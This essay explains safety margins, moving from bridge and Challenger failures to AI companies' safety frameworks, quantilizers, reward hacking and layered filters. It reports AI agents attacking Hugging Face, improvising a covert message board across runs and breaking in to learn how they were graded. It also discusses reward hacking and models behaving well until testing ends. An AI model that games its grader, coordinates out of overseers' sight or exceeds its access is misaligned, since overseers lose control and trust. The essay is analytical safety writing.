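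In the 19th century, suspension bridge designers knew that wind could destroy their bridges, so they added stiffening trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and left those parts out. The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Other slender suspension bridges had already moved alarmingly in the wind, but the designer either didn't know about this or ignored it.

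A good safety record can encourage engineers to reduce margins further. The inspector who passed the Dee Bridge virtually admitted that he approved it because similar bridges seemed to be working. Suppose the warehouse robot's managers start with a written limit of 80 and raise it by 2 after every quarter without an accident, and that exceeding the true limit always causes an accident. The chance that the next increase exceeds the true limit is 1.3 percent after a safe quarter at 80 and 16 percent after a safe quarter at 100, even though there have been no accidents in either case.

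The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. One explanation is that 30 years is long enough for a new generation of engineers to forget why a design method worked and where it stopped working. Sibly and Walker called the interval only "a point for discussion."

Five dates are too few to establish a law. There are about 464 million ways to choose five accidents from 143, and many of those sets will be evenly spaced by chance. Sibly and Walker looked only for established designs that failed in a new way, but deciding which collapses qualify takes judgment.

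The pattern has also done badly as a forecast. In the 1990s the engineer Henry Petroski used it to predict a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, but none occurred. In American Scientist (2004), he proposed that two new footbridges in Paris and London had fulfilled the prediction. Both swayed so much under pedestrians that they had to close, but neither collapsed. After a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that this "might still be in the range," but he later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates. The 30-year rule is almost impossible to prove wrong when what counts is so flexible. The explanation of how engineers lose a margin is more convincing, and it doesn't need a fixed interval.

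### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, once eroding a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

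The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, explained the mistake by comparing the joint to a bridge. Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry a certain load without damage, and under that load a beam cracks one-third of the way through. The bridge has no safety factor, rather than a factor of three, because the design has already failed. The O-rings weren't designed to erode either, and Feynman called their erosion "a clue that something was wrong."

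A safety factor is meaningful only if engineers know roughly how large the load can get. Nobody understood why hot gas eroded some of the space shuttle's O-rings and not others, so the next erosion could easily have been three times as deep. Feynman pointed out that the formula for predicting erosion was sometimes wrong by a factor of two, even on the data it was fitted to.

NASA had in effect replaced its written limit of no erosion with a much looser one, erosion of less than a full radius. Every safe return made the looser limit seem more reasonable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the "normalization of deviance." But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before, and by the calculation behind the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster show only that the risk per flight is probably below about 12 percent.

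The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on AI safety policy, notes that the engineers had no veto.

### Margins in AI companies' frameworks

The leading AI companies set out their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. The first versions limited how much a model could grow between tests, and this limit worked much like a margin. The companies measured growth in *effective compute*, the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a company tests only after each fourfold increase, the dangerous level has to be at least a fourfold increase above the warning level. Otherwise, a model could pass both between tests.

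According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a review of the framework's first version, OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed a fourfold increase between tests, and Google's, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's interval was wiser. Models had developed the ability to learn from examples in a prompt over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous change might conceivably take a threefold increase or less. That is a guess, but outsiders can raise such objections when companies publish their intervals.

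A margin measured in compute gives less warning as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 9, so the fourfold increase that the policy specifies takes about 7.6 months. At twice that rate of progress, it takes 3.8 months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes a compute interval. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning can give models new abilities with less training than before, and that frequent releases call for automated tests. It now runs these tests before every deployment the framework covers. It treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

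OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws, is more explicit about margins. It says that OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" and, for example, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

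This kind of margin has the advantage of growing when tests are poor. Suppose a threshold is at 100 on some scale of ability and a test's error has a standard deviation of 15. To be 95 percent confident that a model is below the threshold, the company needs a score of about 75 or lower. With a better test, whose error has a standard deviation of 5, a score of 92 is enough. But OpenAI doesn't state how much confidence "rule out" requires. If its staff gradually accepted 80 percent confidence instead of 95, the margin on the poorer test would shrink from 25 points to 13, even though the framework hadn't changed.

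Google's margin is the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to a 2025 passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice sets no unit or minimum size for its safety margin, but companies should take into account, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. A company could count how often a model it had judged to be below a threshold turned out within a few months to be above it. That would give AI companies some of the track record that engineers use to set safety factors.

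California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their own thresholds, but it doesn't specify a margin. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can then check their claims. California still has to work out how detailed the frameworks should be.

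A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by setting looser limits. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should at least make it embarrassing to loosen limits in obvious ways.

### Stopping a training run

Most of these margins concern a model's release, but a model can also do harm during training. In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for that stage, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argue that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

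Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in other industries, a safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

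According to 卜's news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover the training itself, the isolation of the model and the monitoring of its behavior. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

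The veto improves on the *Preparedness Framework*, under which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations and company leaders can decide without it. If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 50 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous run, at least one will object 87.5 percent of the time, while a majority will object only 50 percent of the time. But reviewers who read the same document under the same deadline tend to miss the same problems, and all of them work for a company that wants the run to continue.

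The automatic pause resists drift better because the run stops if nobody acts. Its margin is the time allowed for a response, which someone at OpenAI can still lengthen if pauses become too frequent.

### Who can change a margin

| Margin | Measured in | Who can change it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's allowance for undiscovered abilities | No stated unit | Company leaders, with advice from the safety group; the board can reverse them | Test results, better ways of drawing out abilities, yearly reviews |
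| OpenAI's rule for thresholds it can't rule out | Strength of evidence, with no stated level | Executives and safety staff propose changes, the legal team manages them, and two boards oversee major ones | Changes in law, capabilities and safeguards; incidents |
| Google's alert thresholds | Test results | Google | Speed of progress |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Descriptions of ability; for AI research, the speed of progress | The board, under version 2.2 of the policy | Experience with the policy; no detailed list of tests fixed in advance |
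| EU code's safety margin | No stated unit | Each company that signs the code | Expected capability gains, weaknesses in tests and safeguards |
| SB 53 thresholds | Whatever the developer chooses | The developer, with a published justification | Whatever the developer considers relevant |
| OpenAI's automatic pause in training | Response time | OpenAI | Its experience with the guidelines |

None of these margins has a published numerical size, and in every case the company that benefits from a smaller margin also sets its size. Structural engineers, by contrast, usually work to a code that a separate committee wrote.

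### Erosion or learning?

A company can change its safety margin without eroding it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update their policies as they understand the risks better, and boiler makers lowered their safety factors for similar reasons. To tell whether a change is erosion, it helps to ask what the company learned and whether that justifies the new limit.

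A company gains nothing by relaxing a safety commitment until the commitment stops it from doing something it wants to do. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards. A company can easily keep a safety promise under those conditions. A revision deserves more suspicion when it comes just as the promise starts to restrict the company.

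OpenAI had a good technical reason to drop its compute interval. If new abilities no longer require much more compute, an interval measured in compute may miss them. But outsiders could check the interval, and OpenAI replaced it with its own judgment of whether a release has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. The change therefore made later erosion of the margin harder to detect.

Two other parts of the 2025 framework look more like preparation for competitive pressure. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. OpenAI reasons that the rival will already have raised the risk to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. It must also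 stay more protective than the rival. If every company followed this rule, though, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

OpenAI also promises to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it expects to revise this limit, the strictest in its framework, before any model reaches it. That may be sensible, since nobody yet knows what the safeguards should be.

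Legal requirements have partly reversed one cut. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its own framework, because it considered the risk too small to meet its definition of severe harm and thought solutions had to come from society as a whole. Its 2026 document, written to satisfy legal requirements, includes harmful manipulation again but does not yet set risk levels for it. That document also defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths, while the company's own framework defined it as thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

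Anthropic's record is also mixed. It described version 2.2 of its policy, dated May 14, 2025, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The same version narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The exclusion may have been reasonable at that level of risk, but Anthropic made it just before the requirement would have applied.

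The largest revision, version 3.0, came in February 2026. Anthropic separated its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and added a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

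GovAI's defense is reasonable, because a promise that a company would break under pressure provides no real margin. But the defense concerns what one company can realistically promise, and it doesn't show that the old limit was stricter than safety required. The boiler makers had evidence that their old limits were too strict when they lowered their safety factors. By that standard, the weaker commitment is closer to erosion than to learning, although the risk reports make the remaining margin easier for outsiders to examine. METR, for example, criticized Anthropic's evidence in reviews of those reports.

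Companies have also made cautious decisions. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met early. thezvi quotes a report from August that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold, because unreleased models were showing signs of misalignment. OpenAI also wrote that it needed to go beyond its current framework. Both companies gave something up, which they wouldn't have done if they only ever used up their margins. But OpenAI acted soon after a serious incident, and in Rasmussen's model this kind of caution lasts only while something keeps up the pressure.

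In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that companies can also push one another to be safer, because talented people prefer to work for responsible employers. He proposes to keep up that pressure with a law that would add risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. If the law applied to every leading developer, a company that kept its safety margin would lose less ground to rivals. The regulator would still have to decide how large the margin should be.

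## Setting a margin against something that searches

Engineers who set a margin for wind can assume that gusts don't depend on where a structure is weak, since a wing with a loose rivet meets the same weather as a sound one. But an optimizer favors options that look safer than they are, so the options it picks cluster where the AI system's limit is wrong. This is the main objection to borrowing margins from structural engineering.

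Long (2026) makes a broader objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long, a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York, writes that engineers argue a system is acceptably safe by drawing a boundary around it, stating the conditions it will operate in, and usually considering harm from intended use, not adversarial use. Long argues that it isn't clear how to do this for advanced AI, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific questions. The same questions are studied in *agent foundations*, the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions.

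The right safety margin depends on what counts as one agent. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents turned an internal package manager into a message board and pooled discoveries across runs that were supposed to be independent, according to *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026). Autio asks whether "the agent" was the model, one running copy of it, or the whole group. If 1,000 agents each compare 1,000 options and share what they find, the group has searched a million options, so a margin sized for 1,000 is too small.

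Intended use also becomes harder to distinguish from adversarial use, because the system's own search can exploit a filter's mistakes even when the user isn't trying to get around it.

One reply is that engineers do design against adversaries, even if bridge builders mostly don't. A safe with the American TL-30 rating must resist expert testers with power tools for 30 minutes of working time. Cryptographers choose keys so long that nobody could try every possibility, and each extra bit doubles the work. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, looked for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

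This reply is right that a margin against a search should depend on how much searching it has to withstand. But the developer of a learned filter usually doesn't have the good evidence that a cryptographer has about how many guesses an attacker would need. Security engineers also limit the number of guesses. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who could keep trying would soon find it. If the card stops working after three wrong guesses, the thief's chance of finding the PIN is 0.03 percent.

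### A margin that grows with the search

Suppose the robot's planner compares N movements, each with a true danger just above the limit of 100. The errors in their ratings are independent, and F(m) is the probability that an error underestimates the danger by less than m. With a margin of m, all N movements fail the test with probability F(m)^N. To keep the chance that any of them passes at α, the engineers need

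F(m) = (1 − α)^(1/N)

For small α, this is nearly the margin a single movement would need for a risk of α/N. A 1 percent risk over 1,000 movements therefore requires nearly the same margin as a 1-in-100,000 risk for one movement.

| Movements compared | Margin with normal errors | Margin with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 45 |
| 100 | 37 | 222 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 479 |
| 1,000,000 | 56 | 4,790 |

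The normal errors have a standard deviation of 10. The heavy-tailed ones follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, multiplied by 10.

With normal errors, the margin remains practical. A search of 1,000 movements lowers the written limit from 77 to 57, and each further tenfold increase in the search lowers it by at most about 5 more units. With heavy-tailed errors, the margin grows with the cube root of the number of movements searched, so a search 1,000 times as long needs a margin ten times as wide.

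With 100 movements and heavy-tailed errors, the written limit would be −122. If no movement has a true danger below zero, only movements rated at least 122 too low could pass. The limit would therefore admit only movements with grossly wrong ratings, and the robot would nearly always stand still.

### When a wider margin stops helping

A search also makes it more dangerous to underestimate the size of the errors. If their standard deviation is really 15, the margin of 23 for one movement gives a 6 percent risk instead of 1 percent, and the margin of 43 for 1,000 movements gives a risk of about 89 percent.

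N may not mean much either if the planner learns from each rating. A search that uses each rating to rule out half of the remaining movements can single out one in a million in 20 steps. If the planner can home in on the worst error, the engineers need a bound on the largest error anywhere and a margin at least as wide as that bound.

Even a bound isn't enough if the margin removes the safe options first. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, the cutoff was 0.8, and the safety model scored the safe answers that passed at 0.95 and the unsafe ones at 0.90. Raising the cutoff to 0.92 would have blocked every unsafe answer and no additional safe ones, however long the search ran. If the two scores had been swapped, any cutoff that blocked the unsafe answers would also have blocked all the safe ones.

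A developer can check which situation applies. For any reward score s, Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

N · B(s) + e^(−N · A(s))

where A(s) and B(s) are the shares of all draws that pass the filter, score above s, and are safe or unsafe respectively. Suppose that 1 percent of draws are safe answers above s and one in 100,000 is an unsafe one. With 1,000 draws, the bound is about 1 percent. To establish the figure of one in 100,000 by testing alone, though, the developer would need about 300,000 labeled draws without a single unsafe answer above s.

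Widening the margin is reasonable when distance from the limit can be measured, large errors are rare or bounded, the developer controls how long the search runs, and the limit still leaves useful options. A robot arm's distance from a forbidden area may meet these conditions, but a chatbot's answers to people trying to get past its filter generally don't.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

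Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the search itself (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as what a human would probably do. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

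*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A person who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, even without inspecting any. But someone who selects as hard as possible on a faulty measure of quality may end up choosing only among bad apples.

The guarantee follows from a cap on probabilities. If the base distribution picks action a with probability p(a), a quantilizer picks it with probability at most p(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

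expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · (expected harm of the base distribution)

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, however many actions it ranks. No other strategy can get a higher expected score while keeping each action's probability at or below 10 times its probability under the base distribution.

The slower robot, with speeds around 60, can serve as a base distribution. On a given run it has a 0.23 percent chance of exceeding the true limit T:

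| Share to pick from | Average speed | Guaranteed ceiling on the risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speeds | 60.0 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| Top 10 percent | 77.5 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Top 1 percent | 86.7 | 23% | 10% |

An ordinary written limit does better here than the 0.1-quantilizer. A robot that always moves at 76.7 is almost as fast and has half the risk. But the quantilizer needs neither a written limit nor a measure of danger, so it can also work where nobody knows how to write a limit.

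A developer still has to choose q. According to *when to use quantilization*, a quantilizer's guaranteed value is its expected score minus k/q, where k is the hidden harm of the base distribution. If exceeding T is as bad as losing 1,000 units of speed, k is 2.3. Copying the slower robot (q = 1) then guarantees a value of 57.7, picking from its top third (q = 1/3) guarantees 63.9, and picking from its top tenth (q = 0.1) guarantees only 54.1, which is worse than copying.

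Drawing N answers and returning the best one has a similar guarantee. The system can return only an answer it has drawn, and the probability of drawing a given answer at least once is at most N times its probability in a single draw. The expected hidden harm from the best of 10 is therefore at most 10 times that of a single draw. The longest search in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues used 8,192 draws, and a limit of 8,192 times the harm of a single draw is too loose to be useful.

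### Where quantilizers fail

Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If causing harm takes ten steps, and each has a 10 percent chance of being sampled from the base distribution, sampling would complete the sequence about once in 10 billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could complete it every time if each step scored in the top tenth.

A developer could apply the quantilizer to whole plans instead of single steps, but would then need a trusted distribution of plans. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such distributions would come from. Human behavior is a natural source for tasks people already do, but it helps much less with a task nobody has done. A language model's own answers are easy to sample, but some are harmful, and a quantilizer may make those more common.

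The guarantee also assumes that actions can have hidden costs but not hidden benefits. Suppose people occasionally stop the robot to check a strange noise, and this sometimes prevents a fire. A quantilizer that ranks runs by speed will drop the checks. *when to use quantilization* shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known maximum, picking the highest-scoring action can be better. The post leaves open whether any realistic, important task fits Taylor's assumptions.

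A system that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the job for it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer would avoid this if its base distribution gives a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer. Cross and colleagues suggest that such designs could also be easier to correct when people find a mistake in their values, whereas a maximizer might try to get around the correction.

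The main objection to quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is that optimizing less would probably reduce performance significantly, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the score is accurate. The paper therefore concludes that quantilizers are probably not worth using. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but quantilizers do differ in this way from a margin on one particular limit, which doesn't reduce performance when the system is well inside that limit.

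### Other ways to hold a search back

Developers more often restrain a model by penalizing its distance from a reference policy. Unlike a quantilizer's cap, an average penalty can still allow huge increases in the probability of a few bad answers, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* found with heavy-tailed errors. *When to use quantilization* describes another weakness. An agent that subtracts a penalty for unusualness from each action's score, then picks the action with the highest total, still chooses the same action every time, even if that action has a hidden flaw.

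*Early stopping* ends training or search before the true score starts to fall. On the curve that Gao and colleagues measured for the best of n answers, stopping at half the ideal distance from the starting model, or at one and a half times that distance, loses a quarter of the possible gain. Going twice the ideal distance loses all of it, so stopping too early is the safer mistake. But the developer can locate the peak only with a better measure of quality than the score in use. A peak in average quality may also come well after the first rare, dangerous answer.

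Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of training. They found that a model's weights changed direction much more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean ones. Their method takes the main directions of change from a clean run and removes any part of a later update that falls outside them. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, models trained this way took longer to start exploiting shortcuts and better preserved their performance. A delay can be enough if the developer stops training in time, but the method requires a clean run and would not block a shortcut that lies along that run's main directions.

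Developers can also shorten the planning horizon. In *myopic* training, outcomes beyond a set time don't affect the updates, so an agent has no incentive to learn an elaborate scheme whose reward comes after that time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work in which myopic training, combined with feedback from an overseer who approves or rejects each step, prevented multi-step reward hacking. That would help with the ten-step problem, but the agent also misses good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognize.

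All of these methods slow the exploitation of an error without correcting it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reducing optimization pressure can't fix an unreliable reward, and that a reshaped reward can't withstand overly aggressive optimization. It recommends combining limits on a model's drift with changes to the reward, such as capping it or making very high scores count for less.

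### Pessimism about unfamiliar options

A single margin has to be wide enough for the options the developer understands worst. Suppose the robot's planner compares 1,000 movements, and the rating errors have a standard deviation of 5 for familiar movements and 20 for unfamiliar ones. A single margin for both kinds has to be 85, which leaves a written limit of 15. If the engineers can tell the two kinds apart, they can keep the margin of 85 for unfamiliar movements and use 21 for familiar ones, which raises the written limit for familiar movements to 79.

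*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to language models that generate several answers and return the best one. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's reward, which gives a cautious estimate that the true reward should rarely fall below. The method works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. In that case, an answer loses its advantage if it scores highly only because it is unlike the reward model's training data.

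Now the search can exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. If the robot's model treats an unfamiliar movement as familiar, the margin of 21 is barely one standard deviation. A movement just over the true limit then passes 14 percent of the time, and with ten such movements, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one passes. Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble doesn't remove this weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that reward hacking persists when the models share errors.

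Pessimism also discards good ideas, because they can be unusual too. This matters little for a warehouse robot that repeats the same few movements, but a system meant to discover new drugs would lose much of its value.

### Tests that the optimizer never sees

In Wachi and colleagues' experiment, every returned answer had passed the filter, but the HarmBench classifier, a test held back from the selection, still flagged some as unsafe. As the number of draws increased, the Beaver reward model's scores rose, while ratings from another independent judge, GPT-5 mini, fell.

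If the developer added the HarmBench classifier to the filter, the system would probably return fewer unsafe answers, but the classifier would no longer be an independent test. The search would start to favor answers that both models wrongly accept, and the developer would need a third judge to find out how many there were. A developer can therefore use a held-back test to decide when to stop or start again, but the test becomes less useful each time it helps choose what to release.

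Developers can plan for limited reuse. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes 299 clean prompts for a single candidate, with a 5 percent chance of error. If a developer may test up to 20 candidates and stop at the first that passes, dividing that 5 percent among them raises the requirement to 597 prompts. For 1,000 candidates, it is 986. The number grows slowly because each additional prompt makes every bad candidate less likely to pass.

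Those figures apply only if the developer learns nothing more than whether a candidate passed. A developer who sees which prompts failed can train the next candidate on those prompts, and it may pass without improving anywhere else. The system also must not have access to the test. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack broke in to find out how they were being graded.

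A test can also be too small to reveal a problem. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, Joshua Clymer points out that AI systems may have problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

### Barriers that fail separately

With several barriers in place, a dangerous option has to get past all of them. The warehouse's engineers could add a mechanical governor that stops the motor from exceeding 90. The planner can still find a movement whose danger the learned model underestimates, but that error would not affect the governor.

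Two learned filters are less likely to be independent. Reliability engineers often estimate what share of a barrier's failures come from a cause that would defeat the others too. Suppose each filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, and 10 percent of those misses have a shared cause, such as the same mistake in the training labels. Both filters then miss about

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

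or one dangerous answer in 10,000, instead of one in a million. A third filter with the same shared cause hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from that cause. If a search tries 1,000 dangerous answers, the chance that at least one gets past both filters is nearly 10 percent. With independent filters it would be 0.1 percent.

Developers can reduce common causes by using barriers of different kinds. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, describes five that frontier developers use: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Filtering the data limits what the model knows, so a jailbreak that gets past its safety training doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. Access control limits who can use the model and could also cap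 the number of attempts, as with the PIN. But developers use evaluations to design the other safeguards and decide on release, so a mistake in an evaluation can weaken several barriers at once.

*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers first show that each part of a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, then examine how the parts might cause one together. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the second step is needed. A safeguard seemed to have many separate chances to work, but the improvised message board joined the attempts to defeat it into one.

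Extra barriers cost money and cause delays, and people may relax the existing barriers because they trust the new one. Extra barriers are most valuable when an attacker or an optimizer would have to exploit a different kind of error to defeat each one.

### Rules with no scale

A margin like "stay 20 units below the limit" makes sense for a speed but not for a rule like "do not delete the customer's records," because the agent either deletes them or doesn't. A large penalty for deletion doesn't create a real limit either. If the penalty is 1,000 and the agent expects to gain 1,001 by deleting the records, deleting them still scores higher.

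*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much value they would produce. If an AI system calculates that mass murder would be for the best, Barrington argues, it might be right by its own measure of value, but it is much more likely to be badly misaligned. An absolute constraint would stop the system in either case, and would also stop it from replacing humanity with a larger number of happier beings.

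This removes the incentive to trade the rule away, which no finite penalty can do, but it leaves two problems. First, the system may fail to recognize that an act falls under the rule, and a search can find those acts. Second, nearly every act has some tiny chance of causing a forbidden result. If the rule forbids any such chance, the system can do almost nothing. If it allows chances below one in a million, the rule is again a numerical limit, and errors in the estimated chance matter as before.

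For many rules, a developer can build the safety margin into the system around the agent instead of the instruction. An agent with read-only access to the records can't delete them, whatever it concludes about the rule. If it needs to delete some files, the system can move them to a recoverable folder for 30 days or require a person to confirm the action. Like the robot's governor, these measures don't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. But they slow the agent down, and a person who has to confirm hundreds of harmless deletions may stop reading the requests.

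A broader rule, such as putting the whole records folder off limits, protects against misunderstanding and careless steps, but an agent that would break the narrow rule to finish its job may break the broad one too.

### When to set the margin again

A margin can become far too small when the search grows, even if the filter and the written limit stay the same. Suppose the robot's engineers choose a margin of 43 for a planner that compares 1,000 movements, and a faster computer later lets it compare 100,000. The chance that a dangerous movement passes the filter rises from 1 percent to 63 percent. The engineers need a margin of 52 to bring it back to 1 percent.

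A routine accuracy check wouldn't warn the engineers, because the danger ratings themselves would have shown nothing wrong. Developers need to recalculate the margin when they lengthen the search, give an agent new tools, let agents share results, or train the model further against the same filter. New tools may also require new measurements, because they create options whose errors nobody has measured. Long describes safety assurance as continuing from development until the system is retired, which suits a margin that depends on computing power.

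*Embedded Agency* gives a reason to set the margin before failures appear. Different forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear at different levels of optimization, and the adversarial form is especially hard to observe in weak systems. A weak system may not be able to work against its safeguards, and a capable adversary has reason to behave well until testing is over. A developer can therefore collect years of data on ordinary rating errors without seeing a deliberate one.

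### What too much margin costs

The shadow price of a limit measures how much the objective falls when the margin widens slightly, but guarding against a search may require a much wider margin. Suppose a chatbot's filter uses the same scale as the robot's, its errors are normally distributed, and harmless answers' ratings average 40 with a standard deviation of 15. A margin set for a single answer puts the written limit at 77, which blocks 0.7 percent of harmless answers. A margin set for 100 answers blocks 6.4 percent, and one set for 1,000 blocks about 12 percent.

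Some of those answers would have been important to the people asking. A filter that rates questions about drug overdoses as dangerous may block a question from a nurse, or from a parent whose child has swallowed pills. People who meet many pointless refusals may also move to a system with weaker safeguards, or rephrase their requests until one gets through, which adds another search to the one the developer planned for.

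The developer can recover part of that loss by searching less. Cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100 raises the written limit from 57 to 63 and roughly halves the refusals of harmless answers. The apparent quality of the best answer also falls by about 0.7 standard deviations, but some of that quality was only error in the reward model.
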